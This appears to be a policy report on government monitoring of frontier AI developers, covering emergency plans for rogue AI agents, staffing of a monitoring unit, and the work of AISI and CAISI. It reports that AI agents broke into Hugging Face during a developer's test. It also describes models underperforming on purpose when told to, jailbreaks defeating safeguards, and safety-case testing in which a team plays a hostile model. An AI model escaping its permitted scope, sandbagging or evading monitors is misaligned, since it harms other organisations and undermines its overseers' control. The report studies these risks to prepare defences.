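Officials' awareness has improved most since 2024. Narayan, now in the British cabinet, says it is "likely, if not inevitable" that an AI attack will breach the country's cyber defences. British officials who receive a worrying report at least know which minister will want to see it, and American officials could try sending one to the Super Intelligence Force that Donald Trump announced in October.

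*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Part of the difficulty is that policymakers have no shared, usable understanding of the term, according to Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), even though it appears in Californian law and in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

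Detection has improved unevenly. Some developers now have legal duties to report serious incidents, and evaluators work inside two of the leading companies. A US executive order, EO 14409, asks participating developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before releasing them to selected partners, according to FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. This access may reveal a dangerous ability, but it wouldn't alert officials to an agent that misbehaves during the developer's own tests, as happened in July. Most other countries have fewer such arrangements. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), produced for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, assessed 24 countries from public information and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing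 near misses.

Plans for responding to AI incidents are still mostly missing. Britain is well prepared for emergencies in general. The COBR Directorate, formed in 2025 and named after the government's crisis committee, combines long-term preparation with crisis management. Its staff have recently dealt with storms, terrorist attacks and an outbreak of meningitis, but AI is newer to them. On 12 October 2026, the Cabinet Office announced in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* that AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) were working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. It warned that such an incident could develop faster and spread more widely than those governments are used to.

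Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute told ITPro that the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She said that even incident reporting was only under consideration and might apply only to operators of essential services. She is right about the lack of commitments, but agreeing who would respond to an incident doesn't require a new law.

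Britain is also revising its "War Books", the classified plans for a national crisis, for the first time since 2004. In 2027 it will hold its largest home defence exercise in decades, Operation ALBISTON SHADOW, which will rehearse the response to hybrid attacks over several days, according to Defence Online (2026). The organisers could easily add a scenario in which AI agents attack without orders from any state. Ministers would then have to respond without an enemy government to deter or negotiate with.

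The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, ran exercises on AI security incidents in 2024 and published a playbook for sharing information about them in January 2025. The playbook is voluntary and deals mainly with cybersecurity. The government's AI Action Plan, published that July, promised more work on incident response. But the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, considered the plan a high-level blueprint that did not specify who had the authority to do what (CNAS (2025)).

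Researchers have rehearsed more extreme cases than governments are known to have done. In a series of exercises run by RAND, an American research institute, participants play the president's most senior security advisers and recommend a response to an AI crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on a scenario called "Robot Insurgency". Participants wanted rapid analysis of AI and cyber incidents, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed response plan to be in place before such a crisis. Having to improvise for hours probably made a plan more appealing, but the other two requests suggest that participants didn't think a plan would be enough.

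China could extend its national emergency system to AI. Since the early 2000s, the system has followed a framework called "One Plan, Three Systems", which combines emergency plans with the institutions, procedures and laws for carrying them out. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) argues that this provides a foundation for dealing with AI catastrophes, and notes that a governance framework from TC260, a Chinese standards committee, already recognises both loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction as threats. Such a foundation settles who is in charge of an emergency, but officials still need to know what to do about an AI agent.

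Governments also have little practice in warning each other. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, along with a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. Agreement on what counts as an incident and who will answer a call matters more than the name. When the US military shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China declined the American defence secretary's request for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart.

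### What a usable plan contains

A plan should begin with a trigger that people can observe and won't need to argue about. "Loss of control" is a poor trigger because a company could spend days debating whether it has happened. A much better one is "The developer can't account for every running copy of the agent within four hours." This also makes missing information a reason to act, which is useful when the company doesn't yet know what its agents have done.

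If every report led to severe consequences, companies would be slower to report. A developer that expects officials to shut down its research whenever an agent leaves its permitted area will want to be very sure this has happened before reporting it. The lowest level of the plan should therefore place almost no burden on an honest company.

Each decision needs a named post to make it, a deputy and a rule for when neither can be reached. Britain's system of lead departments helps, but an AI incident could plausibly belong to the science department, the department whose service is under attack or the security agencies. Officials should agree which one would lead before an incident happens, so that they don't spend the first meeting deciding.

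The contact list should include computing providers as well as developers, because the company that owns the computers may be able to cut off an agent when its developer can't. It should also include foreign agencies, operators of essential services and independent experts who have agreed to help. Staff need a way to reach these people outside the developer's network, since an agent with access to company email could read the plans for stopping it. They should also keep a paper copy of the list.

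For each action, the plan should cite the law that allows it or mark it as a request, which quickly shows where the government lacks legal power. In September 2026, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed a last-resort power to shut down a malfunctioning AI model, arguing that ministers lacked clear authority to order a shutdown. The government rejected the idea, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack* (2026), replying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models at home wouldn't stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. That is true of AI in general, but an order might well work against a single agent running in one British data centre.

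Wasil and colleagues suggest flowcharts and short instructions, and cite a US government guidebook for accidents involving dangerous goods. A firefighter at a crashed tanker can look up the number on its side and find the immediate hazards and the distance to keep people away, without understanding the chemistry. Instructions for an AI emergency should likewise be usable by a duty officer who doesn't understand how the model was trained.

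Finally, the plan needs conditions for ending the emergency. Without them, restrictions may continue because nobody wants to be responsible for lifting them, or end too soon because the developer says everything is fine.

### A worked example

A British plan, for example, might have three levels for cases in which a developer reports an internal system acting outside its authorised scope. The times and thresholds here are illustrative.

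| Level | Trigger | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An agent left its permitted area, but the developer has stopped it and accounted for every copy | Head of the monitoring unit |
| 2 | It reached another organisation's systems, or the developer can't account for every copy within four hours | AI minister |
| 3 | A copy is running that neither the developer nor a computing provider can stop, or an essential service is failing | Prime minister, through COBR |

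A developer calls the unit on a Saturday night to report that an AI agent with permission to repair software in a test environment has been contacting computers outside the company. Engineers have stopped the copy they found, but they don't know whether there are others.

| Hours after the call | Action | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | The duty officer records what the agent could do and what it reached, and asks the developer to preserve its logs and cancel the agent's passwords | Request |
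| 1–4 | The unit asks computing providers to look for other copies | Request, under arrangements made in advance |
| 4–12 | The NCSC warns affected organisations, and the developer suspends other agents that use the same model | The NCSC's existing role; request |
| 12–24 | Officials and technical experts go to the developer's offices, and the government alerts other states whose systems may be at risk | Prior agreement with the developer; normal diplomatic contacts |
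| 24–48 | The minister decides what to tell the public and whether the developer has done enough | Ministerial decision |

Three hours in, a provider finds a second copy on a rented server in Ireland. British ministers have no power over an Irish data centre, but the provider is on the contact list and shuts the copy down within the hour. The unit also learns that the agent had entered a hospital supplier's systems, which is enough for level 2. The duty officer wakes the minister's private secretary, and the NCSC calls the supplier.

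By Sunday afternoon the developer wants to restart its other agents. Under the plan, it must wait until the developer and the provider have each searched for further copies and found none for seven days, every affected organisation has received a warning, and someone independent has confirmed that the developer has fixed the cause. The minister ends the emergency on the unit's advice. If the developer ignores the plan and restarts its agents on Monday, the minister can object publicly and warn its customers, but may have no legal means of stopping it.

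The same plan would have had mixed results in the real incidents. If Hugging Face's disclosure had counted as a trigger, officials could have called every leading developer on 16 July and asked whether the agents were theirs. OpenAI might then have found the answer sooner than 20 July. In the Australian case, a rule requiring an immediate call would have saved 10 to 40 days, depending on when in August OpenAI discovered the incident. It wouldn't have shortened the delay between June and August, because nobody who could have called knew that anything had happened.

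Officials can test much of this with little effort by ringing every number on a Sunday night and counting how many people answer. A fuller drill would give the duty officer incomplete or wrong information, because that is what a developer would have in the first few hours of a real incident. Somebody then has to fix the problems the drill reveals. Exercise Cygnus, a British rehearsal for pandemic flu in 2016, showed that the country's plans couldn't cope with a severe outbreak. The government hadn't carried out all of the exercise's recommendations when Covid-19 arrived.

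### Plans for events without precedent

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke called some disaster plans "fantasy documents". Organisations wrote them for events they had almost no experience of, such as recovering from a nuclear war, and used them mainly to reassure the public that somebody was in control. An AI contingency plan could easily become one, because nobody has had to stop a highly capable system that was spreading by itself. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if such a system gains significant resources before anyone detects it, so a plan could not credibly promise to contain one within 48 hours.

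Even plans for familiar dangers can be wrong. The Cabinet Office acknowledges that before Covid-19, Britain's worst-case pandemic scenario was based on influenza. The 2024 AI scenarios had the same weakness, since none involved a large group of AI agents breaking into another company during a test.

But much of a plan doesn't depend on predicting the event correctly. Officials would have wanted OpenAI's phone number and a way to warn other organisations, no matter whether its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a hospital or a power company. Declining to plan for an event also doesn't prevent it. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, describe how events overturned the priorities of US presidents, including George W. Bush, who meant to reduce America's global commitments before the attacks of 11 September 2001.

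A contingency plan can commit officials to warning hospitals within six hours, because they can rehearse the warning and time it. It shouldn't rely on a containment method that nobody has tested. For the most extreme cases, officials may have to admit in the plan that the government would disconnect whatever it could and doesn't know whether this would work.

### Emergency powers

A government could abuse powers to halt research, seize a model or disconnect a data centre. Much of the evidence would be secret, and few people outside government could check a minister's claim that a model was out of control. A minister could use such a claim to punish a company that had criticised the government, or to close one developer and leave its rival running. The claim could also lead to a state takeover of the industry. Wasil and colleagues think the United States would probably nationalise AI development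 in their loss-of-control scenario.

Even without a plan, a government in a crisis might be tempted to rush through broader powers than it needs. Parliament can set limits more calmly beforehand. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which the government is now reviewing, lets ministers make emergency regulations when there is a threat of serious damage and existing law isn't enough. The regulations lapse after 30 days, or sooner if Parliament doesn't approve them within a week of receiving them. They can't ban strikes or alter the Human Rights Act. These limits may make ministers reluctant to use the Act, and the government brought in a separate law for Covid-19 instead.

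Time limits on emergency powers are weaker if renewal becomes routine. The US declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year for more than four decades. Renewing an emergency power over AI should therefore require new evidence each time.

Published triggers would also help, because they bind the government as well as the developer. If the law allows a shutdown only when nobody can stop a running copy of a model, a minister who orders one has to claim that this has happened, and a court can later ask for the logs. The same trigger should apply to every developer. The monitoring unit should advise on whether the trigger has been met but shouldn't have the power to order a shutdown, since a developer's staff will say less to officials who can close their company.

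## Staffing the unit and keeping it independent

A contingency plan that could start with a phone call at any hour needs someone on duty to answer it. Keeping one desk staffed at all times takes 8,760 hours a year. An official who works 200 eight-hour days covers 1,600 of those hours, so one desk needs about five and a half full-time posts. A government can size the rest of its monitoring unit the same way, by estimating the hours each task takes.

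### How many people the tasks need

Suppose the unit conducts ten interviews a month at each of five developers, or 600 a year, and two officials each spend a day on every interview, including preparation and notes. That takes 1,200 working days, or six full-time posts at 200 days a year. A lighter programme might have three full rounds a year, each with 30 interviews across the five companies, and two short conversations per company in each of the other nine months. Those 180 interviews would need fewer than two posts. If checking the answers against logs and documents doubled the time per interview, the 600 interviews would need twelve posts.

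Placing officials inside the companies takes more people than any of the unit's other work. US nuclear plants have at least two resident inspectors each, and METR has six people with employee-level access at Anthropic. Placing three officials at each of five developers would require 15 posts, and one of the three at each company would often be on leave.

Three versions of the unit, with posts rounded to whole numbers, might look like this:

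| Task | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 2 (180 a year) | 6 (600 a year) | 12 (600 a year, fully checked) |
| Duty desk | 2 (office hours, on call at night) | 6 (one person at all times) | 11 (two people at all times) |
| Officials at five developers | 5 | 15 | 30 |
| Risk estimates | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Emergency planning and drills | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Law and security | 1 | 3 | 6 |
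| Management and support | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Total | 15 | 43 | 82 |

The figures for risk estimates, planning, law and security are judgements, and somebody else could reasonably double them. There is one management or support post for every six others, a ratio taken from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that has worked out what resources CAISI would need to do its job properly. The institute puts the full cost of a technical post at about $350,000 a year. That covers a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale, plus 80% of that salary for everything else. At that rate the three versions would cost roughly $5 million, $15 million and $29 million a year, excluding computing power and outside contracts.

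A sixth developer would add about five posts to the medium version, nearly all for interviews and on-site officials, while the duty desk would stay the same size. The desk is the easiest place to cut posts. If a national cyber agency already has staff working overnight, they can take the call and wake an official, which would reduce the medium version's desk from six posts to two. Letting the on-site officials do the interviews would save up to six more, but employees may not want to criticise the company to an official who is on friendly terms with their manager.

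### Why machine-learning experts are not enough

The unit can't work without machine-learning researchers, who can tell whether a company tested a model thoroughly enough to find out what it can do and whether a claim about training makes sense. It also needs people with other skills. If a developer reports that an agent has entered a hospital supplier's network, a researcher can explain how the agent did it, but others have to judge whether a hostile state could exploit the opening, notice if an engineer's version of events has changed, and know whom to call at the hospital. A lawyer has to say whether the unit can demand the logs or only ask for them, and a security officer has to keep them from leaking.

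Technical knowledge also doesn't make someone a good forecaster. The AI specialists in the 2022 forecasting tournament underestimated progress in their own field. Besides technical experts, the unit needs people who record forecasts and check them against what happened.

The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertises for technology specialists, lawyers, paralegals and operations staff to enforce the EU's AI Act. It lists ten kinds of technology specialist, including experts in AI infrastructure, the security of model weights, and forecasting. The operations staff would keep track of each company, sort incoming messages and flag missed deadlines or inconsistencies. These checks matter because an inconsistency between what a company wrote in March and what it wrote in June may be the first warning the unit gets.

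The call doesn't list interviewing or emergency planning as a speciality, though legal officers need experience of compliance work such as audits or investigations. A monitoring unit would have to recruit both interviewers and emergency planners. It could find interviewers among bank examiners, nuclear inspectors and fraud investigators, and planners elsewhere in government. These people cost less than machine-learning researchers, and few of them hope to work for an AI company.

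### What existing bodies have and pay

Official figures for the three best-known bodies measure slightly different things. DSIT (2026), the British science department that houses AISI, counts only the institute's technical staff. The EU AI Office's total includes economists and administrative assistants, and the office also promotes AI innovation, according to the European Commission. That total comes from a parliamentary answer reported in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. A fairer comparison would use the number of people in the two units that enforce the rules, given in Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

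CAISI's size is the least certain. The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models* says it has fewer than 200 staff. That may be true, but CAISI's budget of about $15 million a year would pay for only about 43 people at $350,000 each. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill* says Congress allotted it "up to $10,000,000" for 2026. The rest is half of a two-year loan from a government technology fund.

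| | AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Over 100 technical | Under 200, unofficially; budget suggests about 43 | Over 140, of whom 71 in the enforcement units |
| Yearly budget | About £66 million | About $15 million | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Pay | £65,000–£145,000 for a technical programme manager | Up to about $195,000 on the ordinary federal scale | EU scale for contract staff |
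| Planned growth | An extra £120 million | $27 million requested for 2027 | About 40 contract posts in 2027 |

The extra money for AISI reported in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) equals nearly two years of the institute's present budget, based on the yearly figure in Mint's opinion article *AI oversight*.

Developers pay far more than the AI Security Institute (AISI). In 2025, Anthropic's advertisements for research engineers in San Francisco commonly offered over $300,000 a year, before any shares. AISI narrows the gap as far as it can by adding a "technical allowance" to civil service pay. In its August 2026 vacancy for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, the top level has a base salary of £74,605 and an allowance of £70,395, so nearly half the pay comes from outside the normal scale. The employer's pension contribution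 of almost 29% applies only to the base.

A government can also offer researchers wider access to unreleased models than a developer can. Staff at one company rarely see a rival's unreleased models, while AISI promises in its advertisement early access to models from several companies. That will attract some researchers who could earn twice as much elsewhere, though probably fewer of those with high housing costs.

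### Hiring, vetting and turnover

Normal civil service hiring is slow and the salaries are too low for this work, so governments recruit in other ways. In the United States, CAISI can borrow people from other federal agencies, or from outside the federal government through the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. Its parent agency can also pay senior scientists above the usual federal limit. The Institute for Progress considers borrowed staff a stopgap and wants Congress to create a foundation through which industry and charities could pay for fellowships and partnerships. The foundation would bring in skilled people quickly, but a monitoring unit should refuse fellows whose salaries come from the companies it watches.

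Britain uses secondments, in which an employer lends someone for a fixed period. These work well for staff from universities and other departments. But someone seconded from a developer still has a job to return to and a manager there who will decide their next promotion. They could teach officials how training runs work, but they shouldn't take part in interviews or read what rival developers have said.

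Eligibility rules exclude many good candidates. The EU call is open only to EU citizens who have passed a recruitment test and know two official EU languages, which rules out most researchers in London and San Francisco. Contracts start at one year and can run to six in total. AISI may hire people of any nationality, but the August post requires security clearance, for which applicants should normally have lived in Britain for five years. Both rules are reasonable, since officials may read secret intelligence about foreign states. The unit could still reduce the harm by letting recruits start on public material while they wait for clearance, and by giving a reserve of outside experts clearance before an emergency.

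Slow hiring leaves more posts empty when turnover is high. If people stay for two years and each vacancy takes six months to fill, every post is empty a fifth of the time. The medium version, with 43 posts, would then have about 34 staff. Keeping 43 people at work would take 54 posts, or about 48 if people stayed for four years. A pay rise that persuades staff to stay longer may therefore cost less than it seems, and it also helps the unit keep people who remember what a developer promised two years ago.

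### Capture and the revolving door

Capture is when a public body tends to serve the interests of the companies it watches. It can happen without bribery. An official might soften one sentence to keep a good working relationship, then another the next month, and think each change reasonable. Agreeing with a company isn't in itself capture, because the company may be right. A stronger sign would be that the unit's private estimates were regularly more pessimistic than what it told ministers.

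Few people understand frontier AI, and they move between the same employers. The AI Security Institute (AISI) says that its chief technology officer used to lead the governance team at OpenAI, and that its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. GovAI is a research organisation that trains people in AI governance, and its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists both Google DeepMind and AISI among the places its alumni went that year. Former employees know where a company's weaknesses are likely to be, so a unit that excluded them to protect its independence would lose that knowledge. Officials who hope to join a developer later are probably a greater danger, because they have a reason to please it now.

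The usual remedies for conflicts of interest are to make recruits sell their shares, keep them off work involving their former employer, and make them wait before joining a company they monitored. Keeping people off cases is hard for a small team. If three of a team's six interviewers came from OpenAI, only the other three could interview there.

Waiting periods can deter the best candidates. A researcher who could earn $300,000 a year at a developer but accepts $195,000 from the government gives up $210,000 over two years. An unpaid year's wait afterwards could cost another $300,000, unless the researcher found other work. The government could instead keep paying the researcher's government salary during that year. If ten people left the medium version of the unit each year and five of them wanted to join developers, this would cost about $1 million a year, or 6–7% of the unit's staff costs.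 That seems worth paying to make officials more willing to displease developers they might later work for.

Even a recruit who makes large sacrifices to join may not satisfy a suspicious government. Collin Burns left Anthropic, gave up valuable stock and moved across the country to run CAISI. The White House pushed him out after four days. The Next Web reported that the reason was his ties to Anthropic, which the White House was fighting. Anyone at a developer who is considering a similar move now has to consider that they could lose both jobs within a week. A government should decide which ties to a developer it will accept before a candidate resigns.

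### Borrowed access and borrowed computers

If a company can cut off a unit's access, the unit has a reason to soften its criticism of that company. CAISI's agreements with five developers are voluntary, and any of them can withdraw at any time. That possibility can affect what officials write even if no company threatens to withdraw. A legal right of access is the most reliable solution, although companies that must cooperate may answer through lawyers and volunteer less. Without such a right, the unit could ask each developer to agree to give 90 days' notice and reasons before withdrawing, and to let the unit publish both. Some developers would refuse, but their refusal would still be informative.

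Free computing power creates a similar dependence. HM Treasury says Britain is putting £100 million into a new AI biosecurity laboratory, which will also receive up to £200 million in credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Because the laboratory will look for biological threats, relying on these companies is mainly a risk to its budget, but it would be a conflict of interest for a unit that investigates the companies.

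Paying for computing is the obvious remedy, but it could be expensive. The Institute for Progress budgets 8% of staff and overhead costs for computing, which would be about $1.3 million a year for the medium version of the unit. METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 in credits, so that budget would cover three such investigations a year. The unit should either budget for more or use computers that the government already owns.

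### Forecasts from the companies

The Pentagon has relied on developers' predictions more than most governments have. Its contracts called for AI companies to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises" about the dangers of their own future products, according to an extract published by the AI Now Institute. The institute's Heidy Khlaaf doubts the companies' foresight. She also objects that the arrangement is a conflict of interest and that letting AI labs judge life-and-death risks subverts democracy. She would rather the public could rely on independent assessments.

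This conflict of interest can bias a company's forecasts in either direction. A company that wants a defence contract may exaggerate what its next model will do, while one that fears regulation may play down the danger. Officials therefore can't correct for the bias by adjusting every forecast the same way, but they still need the forecasts.

A monitoring unit should write down its own estimate before it reads the company's, and it should score its staff's forecasts as well as the company's. If a developer has been wrong in the same direction four times, an official has good grounds to adjust the fifth forecast. Scoring forecasts this way takes two to four forecasters, and the unit won't know whose forecasts to trust for the first year or two. Paying developers for forecasts makes this harder, because the official who signed the contract will want to show that the forecasts were worth the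 money.

### Pressure from ministers

Ministers can also distort a unit's work, whether or not a company asks them to. In June 2026, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) released a letter to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. A unit that can't publish can still warn ministers in private, but outsiders can't tell whether it has or whether anyone listened.

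British ministers have more ordinary reasons to put pressure on AISI. DSIT is responsible for both the institute and attracting AI investment, so the same minister could receive a report that embarrasses a developer and that developer's plans for a data centre. The minister would only need to delay the report by asking for another month of checks, rather than suppress it.

A law could protect the unit by giving its head a fixed term, requiring it to publish regular reports, and letting a parliamentary committee see the confidential versions. Parliament currently has little control over AISI. The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee complained that it asked in July to meet the institute, waited almost two months for confirmation, and then received a date when its members would be away.

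Independence also reduces the unit's influence. AISI's advertisement mentions "direct lines to No. 10", and its chief technology officer is also the prime minister's AI adviser. A warning from her will reach the prime minister much faster than one from an arm's-length body. The best compromise is probably to keep the unit inside government, where ministers will hear it, but give it the right to send its estimates to the committee without a minister's approval. However, ministers may then be less willing to ask it questions if they don't want the answers on record.

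### A small team or a large inspectorate?

American politicians seem to agree that CAISI is too small. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that it could "benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to establish the centre in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The Institute for Progress estimates that CAISI needs a budget of at least $26 million to be useful and $84 million to do everything the government has asked of it. Much of that money would pay for building tests and setting standards, which a monitoring unit could leave to others.

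A team of 15 can't rotate staff before they grow too close to a company, keep them from monitoring their former employers, or cope with losing its best researcher as easily as a large inspectorate can. If two of its machine-learning experts joined Anthropic in the same month, it might have nobody left who could read a training log.

But a small team can pay each person more, and companies may tell it more because fewer people will know their secrets. A government can also set it up sooner. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office had well over 100 responsibilities and more than 125 staff, and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year. The later count of just over 140 was still short of that goal. The EU has found 71 people for its enforcement units in about two years, so another government shouldn't expect to fill 82 posts in one year.

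A large inspectorate is also of little use without a right of entry, because companies can turn its officials away. A government should therefore begin with the medium version minus its on-site teams, and borrow a night desk from its cyber agency. This would require about 21 posts and cost around $7 million a year. The government can add three officials each time a developer agrees, or is legally required, to give them desks.

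## Institutes that rely on companies' agreement: the United Kingdom and the United States

AISI in Britain and CAISI in the United States have no right of entry, so they see an unreleased model only if its developer agrees to show it to them. In October 2026 the United States added the Super Intelligence Force, a temporary task force of senior officials that also works mainly by talking to the companies. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the Force deals with today's systems as well as hypothetical ones.

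Measured against the four tasks of a monitoring unit, their known work looks like this:

| Task | AISI | CAISI | Super Intelligence Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking developers about their plans | One public request in 2023; regular private interviews not known | An order of June 2026 provides for talks about models under development; their content is not known | Officials claim to be in dialogue with developers |
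| Seeing inside | Tests of unreleased models and safeguards | Tests of unreleased models and safeguards | Not known |
| Estimating whether safety plans work | Published methods, but no published estimate for a company | Not known | A general study of AI risks, commissioned in October 2026 |
| Preparing for failure | Work with the NCSC on incidents involving AI agents | Not known | A reporting system for incidents, still in design |

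The institutes may be doing unpublished work that fills some of the gaps. Testing is the best documented activity, partly because officials can publish a score without revealing a company's plans.

### The British taskforce and the Bletchley request

The British government announced a £100 million taskforce on frontier AI in April 2023 and chose the technology investor Ian Hogarth to lead it that June. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November, and ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

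Before the AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, ministers asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies. Officials listed nine areas to cover, including model testing, the security of model weights, and what a company would do as its models became more capable. Companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI published answers a few days before the summit.

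The Bletchley request remains the clearest case of the British government asking developers about their plans and getting a reply. Ministers had no legal power to require answers, but they had set a deadline and had a list of summit guests, so a company that didn't reply would have stood out. The request had the usual weakness of a questionnaire, in that each company decided how much detail to give. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks that set thresholds for unacceptable risk. Many of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues later graded grew out of that promise.

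The companies were slower to keep their other 2023 promise, to give early access to their models. In April 2024 Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who had helped to propose government monitoring three years earlier, told Politico that testing before release was a nice idea but very difficult to put into practice. That June, a year after the promise, Anthropic gave AISI Claude 3.5 Sonnet to test before release. A government that wants early access should settle the practical details, such as who can connect to which systems and for how many days, when it gets the promise.

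### What AISI has measured

AISI has studied more than 30 frontier systems since November 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* collects the results for models released up to October 2025, so the newest systems will do better than those it covers.

| What AISI tested | Earlier result | Result by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks at the level of an apprentice | Just over 10% success in early 2024 | 50% |
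| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% in late 2023 | Over 40% |
| Simplified steps towards self-replication | 5% in 2023 | 60% |
| Open-ended biology questions, compared with PhD holders | 40% below them in 2022 | 60% above them |

The last row gives a relative comparison. PhD holders scored 38% on AISI's deliberately difficult biology questions, so a model that did 60% better scored about 61%. In 2025 AISI also tested the first model to complete a cyber task that would normally need someone with more than ten years' experience. The length of cyber tasks that models could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months. AISI gave that doubling time as an upper bound, so the true figure may have been shorter.

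One AISI experiment measured how much a model helped people instead of the model's own skill. AISI asked non-experts to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, some with a frontier model and some with only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times higher in the group with the model. Odds differ from probability, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the other group would have. Given the statistical uncertainty in AISI's figure, that 54% could be anywhere from 41% to 66%. Even 41% would be a large effect, although writing a protocol is easier than carrying it out.

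AISI found ways past the safeguards of every system it tested. Some were much harder to defeat than others. For certain malicious requests, experts needed 40 times as much effort with one model as with another released six months apart from it. This is useful evidence about safety plans because it shows that a company can quickly make its safeguards much stronger without making them secure.

On loss of control, AISI found that models could sometimes deliberately underperform in a test when told to, but saw no evidence of models trying to underperform or copy themselves unprompted. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in wasn't self-replication, but it showed that officials could not treat AISI's finding as general reassurance about AI agents.

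According to outside data that AISI cites, models whose weights anyone can download were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. This figure got less attention, though it has the most direct use in contingency planning. If AISI finds a dangerous ability in a closed model in January, ministers can expect it to be freely available between May and September, without any safeguards the first developer applied. Hospitals and DNA suppliers then have a rough date to prepare for.

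The report leaves out some of what a minister would want to know. AISI warns readers not to treat it as a forecast. AISI also deliberately avoids comparing developers, so the public version doesn't show which company is ahead or which has the weakest safeguards. AISI may well share that information with ministers privately.

### Safety cases and strategic awareness

Since 2024 AISI has worked on how developers could write safety cases for frontier models. The simplest kind is an inability argument. The developer lists the ways its model could contribute to a particular harm, such as a major cyberattack, chooses tasks the model would have to complete for each, and shows that the model fails at them. AISI and outside researchers published a template for this argument in 2024.

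An inability argument needs no safeguards, but it no longer holds once the model can do the tasks. Based on AISI's results, a safety case that relied on models failing apprentice-level cyber tasks would have looked strong in early 2024 but been useless by the end of 2025.

The developer then needs a different argument, such as that monitoring and restrictions would stop the model even if it tried to do harm. To test this, a team acts as a hostile model and tries to get past the safeguards. AISI researchers helped sketch such an argument in January 2025, and METR's David Rein did much the same testing at Anthropic a year later. This argument is harder to check remotely than an inability argument because it depends on the company's real monitoring system as well as the model.

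AISI's work on safety cases is the closest it has publicly come to estimating whether a company's plan will work. It has described what a good safety case would look like, but it doesn't appear to have published a judgement on whether any particular company has one.

Strategic awareness means knowing where frontier AI is heading as well as what today's models can do. AISI's trend lines and the expert interviews it commissioned on automating AI research help with this, but they describe the field as a whole. AISI may also regularly ask each developer about its own plans, but it hasn't said so publicly.

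### Changes that followed British and American tests

The best evidence that voluntary testing changes what companies do comes from two accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic published in September 2025. American testers at CAISI had found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with other techniques could take over the agent about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the company's safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic wrote that government testers had found a general method of defeating its safeguards, which led it to restructure them instead of patching the single flaw.

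Both companies chose what to publish, and both had an interest in showing that cooperation works. But their accounts are specific and describe flaws that the companies would have preferred not to have. They also show that government influence was limited, because in each case the government helped a company do something it already wanted to do. Neither company described cancelling or delaying a release because officials thought it unwise, which would be a much harder test of a voluntary relationship.

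Effects on ministers are harder to trace, but AISI's findings do reach them. Its chief technology officer advises the prime minister, and Kanishka Narayan relied on its research when Parliament asked how the government was preparing for loss of control. His answer also suggests a risk that a government with a respected testing institute may point to research when asked for a plan.

### From the US AI Safety Institute to CAISI

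The US institute began under the Biden administration in 2023 and signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. Later that year, it joined AISI in testing an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that it continued testing models, although many had expected it to turn from safety to speeding up AI.

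CAISI's most critical published results concern a company with which it had no agreement. In autumn 2025 it evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose weights anyone can download. When testers used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. CAISI could publish this without risking any of its access. Equally critical results about a company that could stop cooperating would be more reassuring about CAISI's independence.

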